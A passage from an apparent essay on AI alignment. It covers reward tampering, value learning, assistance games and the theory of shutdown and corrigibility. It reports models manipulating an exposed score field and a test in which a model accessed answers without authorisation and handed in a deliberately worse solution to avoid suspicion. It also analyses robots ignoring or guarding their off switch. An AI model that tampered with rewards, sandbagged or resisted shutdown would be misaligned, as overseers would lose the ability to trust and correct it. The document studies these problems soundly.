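The argument from diamonds is strong against the strict plan, in which the agent pursues the score itself, but weaker against a looser version that Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, accepted in an exchange with Turner. Suppose a person watches an agent through a window and presses a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin. The aim is to train an agent that wants gold coins. A fake video in the window could fool the person, but an agent that wants gold coins has no reason to make one. Hubinger expected that designers would still need more reward data in practice, to rule out an interest in silver coins and perhaps to discourage deception. Turner disagreed with this version much less than with the strict one. Hubinger has also said that his biggest mistake with the terminology was that it presumes the right method is to find an aligned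 objective and train a model to optimise it.

Turner agrees that a designer should reward a chess program for winning and not worry about which habits each reward teaches. The rules define a win exactly, and the whole board is visible. He doubts that the same approach suits general intelligence, where the important outcomes are harder to define and observe.

Another reply is that researchers understand rewards much better than they understand the values that networks learn. Turner accepts this, but points out that building an agent that really pursues its objective also requires knowing how training shapes a network. One commenter agreed that reward works like a chisel but concluded, more gloomily, that if the reward doesn't determine the goal, designers have even less control than they thought. This is a fair criticism of the essay's optimism. Turner shows that a reward need not be a perfect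 description, but he doesn't show how to predict which rewards will produce which values, and he regards that as the main unsolved problem.

Later evidence is mixed for him. He argued that agents probably won't end up primarily optimising their reward, but the late version of o3 shows that heavy reinforcement learning can push a model in that direction. If models do become reward-seeking, though, his warning about agents that look for errors in their evaluations applies directly to them.

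### When the agent can change the signal

A reward function that is correct in every situation can still fail, because a physical machine has to compute it and an agent may change that machine or its output. This is called reward tampering, and it differs from exploiting an inaccurate reward function.

Turner argues that strict outer alignment is impossible for a reward in the real world, because however high the reward is when the agent does what people want, the agent can get a higher one by altering the output. Penalties for tampering don't solve the problem if the agent cares about its total reward over a long time. Suppose honest work earns 1 point a step for 1,000 steps. Tampering takes ten steps, each with a penalty of 100 points, and then lets the agent give itself 100 points a step for the remaining 990. Honest work earns 1,000 points and tampering earns 98,000. A penalty of more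 than 9,800 points a step would reverse the comparison, unless the agent can also give itself a larger reward.

Whether an agent has a reason to tamper with its score depends on its goal. A false record of coins helps an agent whose goal is a high score, but not one whose goal is to collect coins. Training can also turn an agent that pursues coins into one that pursues a high score. If the agent alters its score by accident, the altered score reinforces whatever led to the accident.

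Language models already learn simple forms of tampering when researchers make it possible. In one of the four controlled environments used in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned to manipulate an exposed score field. The paper also found that a model's ordinary performance can stay the same or improve while a hidden shortcut becomes more common, so a developer who watches only performance may miss the shortcut. Højmark and colleagues cite a related case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

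The obvious defence is to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. Researchers studying training can fairly assume that this has worked, but they should state the assumption, because a correct reward function doesn't guarantee that the training process receives the right reward. The training process can also receive the wrong reward because, as *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out, a perfect reward may require too many resources to use directly, and the learned model that replaces it will make mistakes.

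### Choosing a reward for what it teaches

Even a correct reward that nobody can alter may be a poor choice for training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared several rewards on a task in which a model had to explain which features led to a decision. An exact reward for the explanation raised the average score on unseen cases from 0.731 to 0.871 in 150 training steps. A reward for the outcome alone gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the score fell to 0.714. The result for the exact reward comes from only two training runs, but the gap fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a model can learn slowly from an accurate reward.

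A correct judgment can also weaken a value that the trainers want the AI to have. Turner imagines an AI that cares about people and must not leave its laboratory without permission. Its trainers simulate a situation in which it believes that someone outside will die unless it leaves at once. It leaves, and they penalise it. The penalty is correct if the rule is absolute, but it also weakens the concern for others that made the AI leave. Turner describes this worry as mostly theoretical. The trainers could avoid the risk by testing obedience in situations where nobody's life seems to depend on breaking the rule.

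Researchers can therefore legitimately assume a correct reward to study how training fails. The CoinRun result doesn't depend on whether coins are worth having. Researchers who report a success under the same assumption should also state which other goals would have earned the same reward on the training tasks, which model the training started from, and whether the agent could affect the reward signal.

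Even with a correct reward function, the design of training still depends on the values. A designer can score any level but can't train on every possible one, and so has to decide what to vary. Shah and colleagues varied the position of the coin because they knew that the coin mattered regardless of where it was. For an agent that will work among people, the same decision requires knowing which differences between situations matter to those people.

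## Can the goal be learned before the agent acts?

A designer who doesn't know what matters to people could find out before training the agent. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed roughly this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A reward model learns from a user's feedback what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The user only has to judge results, which is often easier than demonstrating the task. Developers can examine the reward model separately from the agent and can later pair it with a more capable agent. Leike and colleagues claimed that, given enough feedback, the method suits any user's preferences and any ethical theory.

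In their design, though, the reward model and the agent learn at the same time, so the user can correct the model's errors when the agent starts to exploit them. In an experiment with Atari games and a frozen reward model, the agent's score according to the model rose while its actual game score collapsed. The best reward may also depend on the agent's weaknesses. A clumsy robot, for example, may need a penalty for going near a staircase that a more skilled one could use safely.

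Even the method that separates learning the goal from learning how to achieve it doesn't finish one before starting the other. In some cases an agent can learn the goal first without loss, but each case has conditions.

### When the agent has nothing more to learn

Suppose the learning is over and has left several candidate rewards, each with a probability. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved that the agent should then act on the average of the candidates. In a known environment, a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each situation, and the weights depend only on how often and how soon the policy leads there. If w(π) stands for the weights of policy π and R for the rewards, then

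E[w(π) · R] = w(π) · E[R].

Scoring a policy by every candidate and averaging the scores gives the same number as averaging the candidates first.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. A robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. After watching the person, it believes θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1/3, so the average is 1/6. On average, 90 staples are then worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15. The robot should make staples, and it doesn't need to know θ more exactly to choose them.

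The theorem assumes that the candidates share a common scale. Suppose one candidate gives 1 for a paperclip and 0 for a staple, the other does the reverse, and both are equally likely. Their average values paperclips and staples equally. If the second candidate gave 10 for a staple instead of 1, an agent using it alone would behave the same way, but the average would favour staples. So before the agent can take an average, someone has to make a value judgment about how much a staple matters to a person who wants staples, compared with how much a paperclip matters to a person who wants paperclips.

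### Aiming at a target while still learning it

Control engineers have shown that a controller can act as if its best estimate of a system's state were exact, even while it is still learning, if the system responds linearly to its controls, the cost is quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. The unknown is usually a physical state, such as an aircraft's position, but similar reasoning works for a simple unknown goal.

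Suppose a heating system doesn't know its owner's preferred temperature θ, and the discomfort at temperature T is (T − θ)². If m is the system's average estimate of θ, the expected discomfort is

E[(T − θ)²] = (T − m)² + Var(θ).

The system can change only the first term, so it sets the temperature to m. If the estimate m is 20 degrees and the variance is 4, the average loss is 4 at 20 degrees and 8 at 22 degrees.

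This stops working if the temperature affects what the system learns. An owner who complains only when the room is more than three degrees off may say nothing for weeks at 20 degrees, while an hour at 23 might reveal a lot, so the system has a reason to experiment. The quadratic cost also assumes that a room that is too cold is exactly as bad for the owner as one that is too warm by the same amount. For a frail owner who suffers much more from cold, the best setting is above m, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the estimate is.

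### Exploring before the goal arrives

The agent can also learn about its surroundings first and receive its goal later. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much exploration this requires. Their agent explores without any reward and records what happens. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must find a nearly optimal policy from the record alone.

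The algorithm makes reaching each situation the goal in turn, so the agent learns a policy for getting there. It then picks among these policies at random, tries different actions and records the results. It builds a model of the environment from this record and can use the model to plan for any number of reward functions.

Let S be the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the allowed error. Learning with a known reward takes about SAH²/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Exploring for any possible reward takes at least about S²AH²/ε², or S times as many. In a building with 1,000 locations, exploration that takes a day for a known goal would take nearly three years for an unknown one. The number of episodes the algorithm needs also has this extra factor of S, though it rises faster with H than the lower limit does.

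Knowing something about the goal reduces the exploration needed. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method for planning with N reward functions in which the amount of exploration grows with S times the logarithm of N instead of with S². For a million reward functions, that logarithm is only about 14. In very large environments, the agent needs some structure it can use to generalise, and not every kind is enough. According to *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021), earlier researchers proved that if the only structure is that the best achievable values are a linear function of known features, the number of episodes can grow exponentially with H. The 2021 paper's method avoids this growth by using stronger assumptions about how the environment works.

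The agent can collect facts about the world before anyone has settled the goal, and researchers can calculate how much data this takes. But it still depends on two assumptions about values. The first is that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, which lets the algorithm ignore situations that are almost impossible to reach. If one of those situations were a fire a million times worse than any ordinary mistake, fitting it onto that scale would make the differences between ordinary outcomes tiny, and ε would have to shrink with them. Making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data.

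The second assumption is that exploring does no harm. A robot that must try everything within reach will also try the staircase and the medicine cabinet. Leike and colleagues noted that an agent in the real world has to learn about unsafe situations without visiting them. Someone must tell it which situations are unsafe before it acts, and that information is already part of the goal.

### Assistance games

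An alternative is to let the agent learn the goal while it acts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained this idea on the podcast AXRP (2021). In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share one goal, but only the person knows what it is at the start. At every step, both act and receive the same reward. The system doesn't adopt the person's wants as its own, so if it learns that the person wants coffee, it makes coffee for them but doesn't want to drink any. One example is the off-switch game, in which the person may want to turn the system off.

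Because both players gain when the robot learns, the person has a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.49 in the office supplies example, and the person can make two items while the robot watches. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each item is worth 1.00. If the person makes two staples, the robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

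Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that doing a task expertly is not always the best way to teach it. They also simulated people guiding a robot around a grid, across 500 random goals. The robot did significantly better afterwards when the simulated people chose routes that were informative about the goal than when they took the most rewarding route. A system that expects ordinary expert behaviour may therefore misread people who are trying to help it learn.

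### Asking at the right time

In that example the robot still finishes learning before it acts. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares this approach with full assistance and argues that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better, partly because which questions are useful often depends on what the agent finds.

Suppose a robot has to cook dinner from the one ingredient in the kitchen. The ingredient is equally likely to be any of 20, and each requires a different question about how the owner likes it. A good dinner earns the robot 10 points, and each question loses it 1. If the robot asks all 20 questions before it checks the ingredient, it scores 10 − 20 = −10. If it checks first, it asks one question and scores 9.

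Asking every question is a poor plan even for a robot that can't look first. Each question has only a 1 in 20 chance of mattering, so its answer is worth at most 0.5, which is less than the robot loses by asking. That robot should guess without asking. If it guesses right half the time, it nets 5, which is 4 less than the robot that looks first.

Timing also matters when the answer will come later. Suppose the owner has gone out and will say at noon whether some apples are for a pie or for eating fresh. The chance of a pie is 60%, the right result is worth 10, and the wrong one is worth nothing. A robot that acts on its average estimate bakes the pie now, for an expected value of 6. If it does nothing until noon, the food is late and worth 8. Both uses require washed apples, so if the robot washes them while it waits, the food is less late and worth 9. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem doesn't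 apply here, because the robot can still learn what the apples are for.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies this case in general, under the name "delayed specification assistance games". The agent learns the true reward function after some time, and the best policy balances expected reward against the ability to pursue a range of possible rewards later. The model is simple because the person communicates the whole reward function in a single turn.

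A designer can reproduce some of this behaviour by adding stages, such as looking, then asking, then cooking. This is sensible for a short task, but in a long one each action can raise new questions, which people are bad at anticipating. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out that developers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when people are least sure what information would help the agent.

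### Building a house from an unseen plan

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on tiny problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house, but only the person can see the plan. The building space is 11 × 10 × 10 cells, with ten types of block, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

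An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built between 0% and about 7% of the house, depending on how the researchers adjusted the training. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose what to do. On new houses, with a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the structure, and the number of blocks the person had to place or remove fell from 200 to 158.

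One part of this system predicts the goal and another chooses actions, much as in reward modelling, but both run at every step. This design keeps the advantages of separate parts without requiring the system to finish learning the goal before it acts.

With a more realistic simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house, compared with 3% for one that had learned to imitate an expert human helper. Real participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7, and an expert human's at 4.0. They were impressed that the first assistant learned from corrections. After a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them. The study didn't include a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, because that method is hard to apply to this game. So the study doesn't show that assistance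 games would do better.

The assistant also had a lot of help with the goal. Its developers trained it on a collection of houses and gave it the correct score for each, so it only had to work out which kind of house the person wanted. They also needed a model of how people build, which they based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. In a less tidy task, developers would still face the value specification problem, because they would have to describe the possible goals and how people reveal them. If the true goal isn't among those possibilities, more observation may only make the assistant more confident in a wrong one.

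### How quickly a pair can learn

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds together. In each round, the person acts on a preference that the assistant can't see. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper compares how well they do with the best fixed pair of rules, one for how the person acts on each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each action. Even with only ten preferences, and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 30 billion such pairs.

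They found efficient algorithms whose total reward over T rounds falls short of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward by an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on how sequences of the person's actions translate into rules for the assistant, the total shortfall grows only as √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 1 − 1/e unless two classes of problem, RP and NP, are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

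These guarantees hold only if the person also follows an algorithm and changes strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The person's preferences can differ from round to round, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved fundamental limits on learning if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. The guarantees therefore don't cover an assistant that changes what people want.

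### Whether this carries over to deep learning

Rohin Shah thinks assistance games are a good framework but doubts that they offer a solution if advanced AI comes from scaling up deep learning. Their safety benefits depend on the trained program itself remaining uncertain about what people want and learning from their behaviour. A program that reasons this way and one that doesn't can behave alike throughout training, just as a program that seeks the coin and one that seeks the wall can in CoinRun.

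AssistanceZero seems to avoid this problem when it uses search, because developers can read its predictions of the goal and the search uses them. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that the assistant did just as well when they turned off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. Leaving out the search is convenient for engineers, but they can then no longer be sure that the predicted goal determines the action.

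The paper proposes a similar method for language models. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant doesn't know at first, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it by the end of the conversation. This would reward the assistant for asking clarifying questions. It wouldn't resolve Shah's doubt, since an assistant could learn which questions earn reward without being uncertain about what the user wants.

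### An agent that influences its own lesson

An agent that acts while it learns can also affect what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that is undecided between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, with a 50% probability for each. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right.

If the agent asks which is right, it will bake one cake if the answer is cakes and cause three deaths if the answer is deaths, for an average value of 2. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which has a 50% chance of being right and so an expected value of 1.5. A well-designed agent therefore asks. But a designer can easily make the mistake of having the agent judge its future actions by its present, undecided values. One cake then counts as 0.5 and three deaths as 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on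 average and not asking is worth 1.5, and the agent prefers not to ask.

Correcting that mistake isn't enough. Suppose the agent can predict that the programmers will say "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leaves its values undecided and is worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking. If it could instead either bake three cakes or cause one death, it would try hard to get the programmers to ask it to bake.

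Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the agent's expected probability that a given value is correct. The same rule holds for ordinary evidence, since someone who knows that a test will come back positive should already believe what a positive result would show. The rule must also hold conditional on any fact. Otherwise an agent could gain by not hearing a statement such as "the right value is the one that is harder to satisfy". Such a statement makes neither value more probable on average, but it leaves the agent able to achieve less.

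A standard assistance game satisfies this rule because the person's goal is fixed at the start and an answer is only evidence about it. The problem returns if the answer determines what the agent will value. Armstrong suggests that such an agent might question people when they are tired or ask leading questions. An agent with an accurate model of people would discount answers it got that way, but an agent that accepts whatever it hears has no reason to discount them.

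Armstrong also describes a design that doesn't need probabilities over values. When the agent's utility function changes from u to v, its designers adjust its total utility to

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change).

The adjustment cancels any expected gain or loss from the change, so the agent neither resists it nor tries to bring it about. Designers can use this formula without knowing what u and v will be, so it is one of the better examples of a rule they can settle before the values. But it has a serious drawback, which Armstrong acknowledges. The agent will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now. A robot that values tidiness today and will value its owner's comfort from tomorrow would throw out the beds today to make the room slightly tidier.

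### People who are still working out what they want

In the cases so far, the person has known the goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) considers a robot that helps someone who is still learning which options they like. A person who tries a new restaurant on Monday may only be curious, but a robot that treats the visit as a settled preference may book a table there for the rest of the week. In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of the researchers still counted the need to model the person's learning among the main contributions, but worried that the setting was too simple to be interesting.

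People can also learn about their values by thinking. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first they see two options, dividing it or fighting over it, and each considers the two equally good. After some reflection, the arborist realises that the important part is the seeds, for growing more trees, and the baker realises that it is the rind, for making pastries. They can now distinguish two ways of dividing the orange. Giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker is better for both of them, and the reverse is worse for both.

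London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, pausing to refine one's values in this way has positive expected utility. For example, suppose the baker values dividing the orange and fighting at 5 each. If there are two equally likely ways of dividing it, worth 8 and 2, their average is still 5, but the baker can now choose the one worth 8. The result covers making existing commitments more precise, but not experiences that transform what someone cares about.

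A reward model trained before this reflection would have learned, correctly, that the baker was indifferent between dividing and fighting. More data from the same period would only have confirmed it. A system that stops learning people's goals will miss any later improvement of this kind, so learning has to continue as people face new choices.

London and Mohseni assume that people can't predict which way a refinement will move their values, a condition much like Armstrong's. But an AI adviser may be able to predict this even when the person can't. If the adviser tells the baker only how dividing the orange could go badly, the baker will decide to fight even if every distinction the adviser draws is accurate.

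## Can shutdown and correction be designed without the values?

If people's values can change, and an AI system can learn them wrongly, people need to be able to stop the system and correct it. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to be corrected, changed or shut down by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted a system that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It should also tend to repair its safety measures when they break, and keep itself correctable as it develops.

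People want to be able to shut down and correct a system mainly because its values may be wrong. A researcher who assumes the values are right assumes away the main reason for a shutdown button, and may then find that the system does better without one.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to maximise a person's utility but which may not know what that utility is. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

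Suppose a garden robot is considering felling an old tree. It gives a 60% chance to the owner wanting the tree gone, which would make felling it worth 10, and a 40% chance to the owner loving the tree, which would make felling it worth −20. Being switched off is worth 0. The robot's options are then worth:

- **Felling the tree now:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Waiting for an owner who always decides correctly:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

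The robot waits for the person to decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the other options if the person decides rationally, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot must also treat the person's decision as evidence of whether the action is good. If it thought the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1, and it would do better to switch itself off.

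Now suppose the robot is certain that felling the tree is worth 10. If the owner never errs, waiting for the owner's decision is also worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. If the owner errs one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so the robot ignores the switch and fells the tree. This is good for the owner if the robot is right, but the robot makes the same calculation when it is wrong. If the owner loves the tree, felling it loses 20, while waiting would have lost 2 on average.

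If its owner errs one time in ten, the robot ignores the switch once it is more than about 95% confident that felling is right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch enabled.

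A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Putting a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible, because the car's goal is clear and the child's judgment is poor.

An off switch is still useful when the robot's utility function is correct, because the person may know facts that the robot lacks. For example, a robot may be right that its owner wants a tree removed but not know that a child has climbed it. The owner's order to stop is then evidence about the tree, not about the owner's values. Researchers can therefore assume correct values and still study shutdown as a remedy for factual mistakes, but their results won't show what happens when the robot's values are wrong.

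### Errors the system does not suspect

Uncertainty protects people only against errors to which the system assigns some probability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the formal version of an assistance game. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to a person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1. The system learns about θ from the person's orders, but there is a 10% chance that its programmers made a sign error and wrote 2 + 52θ.

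A system with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it learns about θ. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. These cases lower the expected value by 2.5, and the person gains at most 2 in any other case, so the expected value is negative whatever orders the person gives.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey that instruction, the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system does something else. The expected value is then 0.9, since a sound system yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0. But if the faulty system can avoid the situation where the instruction works, it will, and the expected value is negative again.

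Carey noted that a wrong prior (the probabilities a system starts with) can cause the same problem, for example one that assigns zero probability to the true goal.

He also considered a check for such errors that Milli and colleagues had proposed. The system follows the person's orders for a fixed period and may act independently afterwards only if it predicted them accurately. But if its model of the world treats a good action and a bad one as the same, it will predict the orders perfectly and pass the check. It may then choose the bad action every time, and so never shut down when shutting down is the good action.

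The favourable theorems about uncertain robots thus replace a correct utility function with a correct prior over utility functions.

### When the system has finished learning

Yudkowsky raised a related objection, the problem of "fully updated deference". An AI that is uncertain about its goal may defer to people because they know more about that goal. But it could learn what they know by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it may resist shutdown before then.

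In the garden example, waiting for an owner who is wrong one time in ten is worth 4.6 to the uncertain robot. If it could instead study the owner until it knew for certain whether the tree should go, and then act on its own, that would be worth 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the owner away from the switch while it studies.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to ask, but nothing people say about colour will persuade it to stop, because it has no doubt about the paperclips.

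Defenders of assistance games reply that a robot whose hypotheses include the truth is right to override the owner, since the value of 6 is a real gain for the owner. They see the objection as one about a bad prior. They add that a system may have a lot to learn before it reaches that point, and its uncertainty can be useful until then.

This reply is correct about the robot in the example, but it gives up the safety people wanted from corrigibility. Suppose the owner would like less shade but cares far more about a rare bird's nest in the tree, and the robot's hypotheses cover only shade. As it studies the owner, it becomes more confident that it should fell the tree, and it treats the order to stop as one of the owner's occasional mistakes. Uncertainty can make a system defer for a time, but people would still need a shutdown button that works when the system's hypotheses are wrong.

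### Adding shutdown to an arbitrary goal

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders any agent that treats its goal as settled, whatever that goal is. Soares and colleagues asked whether designers could add shutdown behaviour to any utility function, even a wrong one. The main method they examined, utility indifference, came from earlier work by Armstrong.

Suppose a robot's ordinary utility function counts trimmed hedges, and the robot expects to trim ten if nobody presses the shutdown button. Its designers write a second utility function that gives 1 for being off and 0 otherwise. The simplest combination uses the hedge function if nobody presses the button and the shutdown function if someone does. The robot then prevents the press, because 10 is more than 1. If the designers raise the shutdown reward to 100, the robot presses the button itself.

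Utility indifference adds a payment that makes the two cases equally good. Let N be the utility the robot expects if nobody presses the button, S the utility it expects from the shutdown function if someone does, and p the probability of a press. The payment is N − S, which is 9 in this case. The robot's expected utility is then

p(S + N − S) + (1 − p)N = N.

The probability p has disappeared, so the robot gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. After a press, the payment is a constant, so the robot can raise its utility further only by shutting down. The method works the same way if N is 10,000, or if the robot's goal is to uproot every hedge in the country. It is a special case of Armstrong's later formula for changes of values, which also works for any goal.

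The same property causes the method's failures. Because p has no effect on the robot's utility, the robot plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It may climb a ladder with a running chainsaw, even if a shutdown halfway up would drop the saw on someone. It also has no reason to repair a broken button, so it will leave the button broken if repairs take any time away from trimming.

The result also depends on when the designers calculate the compensating reward. Carey examined a version that gives the system the reward it would expect to earn from the point when people could shut it down. The system lets people shut it down if avoiding that point would leave it slightly worse off. But it avoids that point if doing so brings a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts. For the same reason, it may build helpers without a button.

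The designers could instead give the system the same reward for shutting down that it would have received by avoiding shutdown. This makes it exactly indifferent to shutdown, so its preferences often don't determine what it does. The designers could tell it to obey the person whenever it is indifferent, but it would be indifferent whenever it could be shut down, so it would need orders all the time. Carey left the problem open but suggested aiming for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, and a system with a slight incentive to keep the module even if its reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong.

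The shutdown function can also depend on values. Turning off a hedge trimmer is simple, but a surgical robot that stops during an operation may kill the patient. The robot's designers can't define a safe way to stop without deciding which harms it may cause while stopping.

Another approach changes how the system learns. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can be safely interruptible, meaning repeated interruptions don't distort what the agent learns. *The Veto Variable* points out that this guarantee holds only for particular algorithms and only in the limit of long learning, so it does not cover every agent a developer might deploy.

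### What the shutdown theorems assume

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the difficulty affects more than one method. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the conditions the proof assumes. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. The agent prefers a higher chance of a better prospect, and it doesn't care about swaps between prospects it considers equally good. It plans by working backwards from its later choices. It cares about what follows from tampering with the shutdown button, but not about the tampering itself.

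Such an agent will reliably prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. The theorem holds regardless of what the agent values, so it applies to an agent with perfect values as well as to one that wants only paperclips, although people would have less reason to object to the first agent's behavior.

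Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something foul than drop it, but drops it when asked. An AI that cares about people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't show that an AI would ignore an urgent warning and cause a catastrophe.

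This is a fair limit on what follows from the theorem. But his remedy requires an AI that cares enough about people's wishes or safety, and has accurate enough beliefs about them, to respond properly to the warning. A designer who wants shutdown to work whatever the AI's values are can't assume that.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that training determines an agent's behaviour only in situations it has visited, and that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits that behaviour. The agent may then reach a new situation where it can either shut down or move to a place it can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the rewards for being off and for that place turns any reward function that favours shutdown into an equally likely one that favours staying on. With one such place, the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most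 about a half, and with nine it is at most about a tenth.

This argument assumes that training gives no evidence about how a system will behave in new situations, though it doesn't assume good values. Thorstad rejects this assumption by pointing out that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. He is right that modern AI systems generalise in this way and that treating all reward functions as equally likely is unrealistic. Developers still have to find out whether a particular system has learned the right lesson about shutdown.

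### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own proposal is to give agents incomplete preferences. An agent can prefer one outcome to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. For example, it prefers trimming ten hedges in an hour to trimming five in an hour, but has no preference between trimming five in an hour and ten in two hours.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. In the earlier example, an extra $100 didn't sway the person who couldn't rank two countries. An indifferent agent will avoid its shutdown button for one extra hedge, which is how utility indifference fails. An agent with no preference about running times still has none when the longer run includes an extra hedge. Thornley also needs the agent to be neutral when it is uncertain, so that it won't give anything up to shift probability from one running time to another.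 *The Veto Variable* notes that this approach doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its objective.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested a training method for such agents in 2026. Thorstad describes their experiments, in which agents moved around a grid, collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The reward function favours agents that vary the length of the game while collecting as many coins as they can in each length. The researchers measured neutrality by

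−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, this is highest, at 1, when the agent chooses each half the time. They measured usefulness by the coins an agent collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad argues that an agent can get a perfect usefulness score and still do much worse than a standard agent. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a game of two steps or two coins in a game of five. A standard agent always extends the game and gets two coins. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5, but its usefulness score is still perfect. If the longer game had 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and still have a perfect score.

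The proposal comes closer than most to a rule that designers can settle before they specify the values, because it doesn't restrict what the agent prefers among outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. But the values determine how much people lose by using it. A neutral agent running a hospital's ventilators would be as willing to stop early as to continue unless its designers wrote an exception, and they would need to know what matters in the hospital to write it.

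The proposal also covers shutdown better than other kinds of correction. Changing an agent's goal while it is running doesn't change how long it runs, so the agent may prefer to prevent the change. Engineers can avoid this by switching the agent off first. Neutrality also doesn't prevent harm before shutdown. For example, a garden robot that never resists being switched off can still cut down the wrong tree while its owner is out.

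### Ranking control above the task

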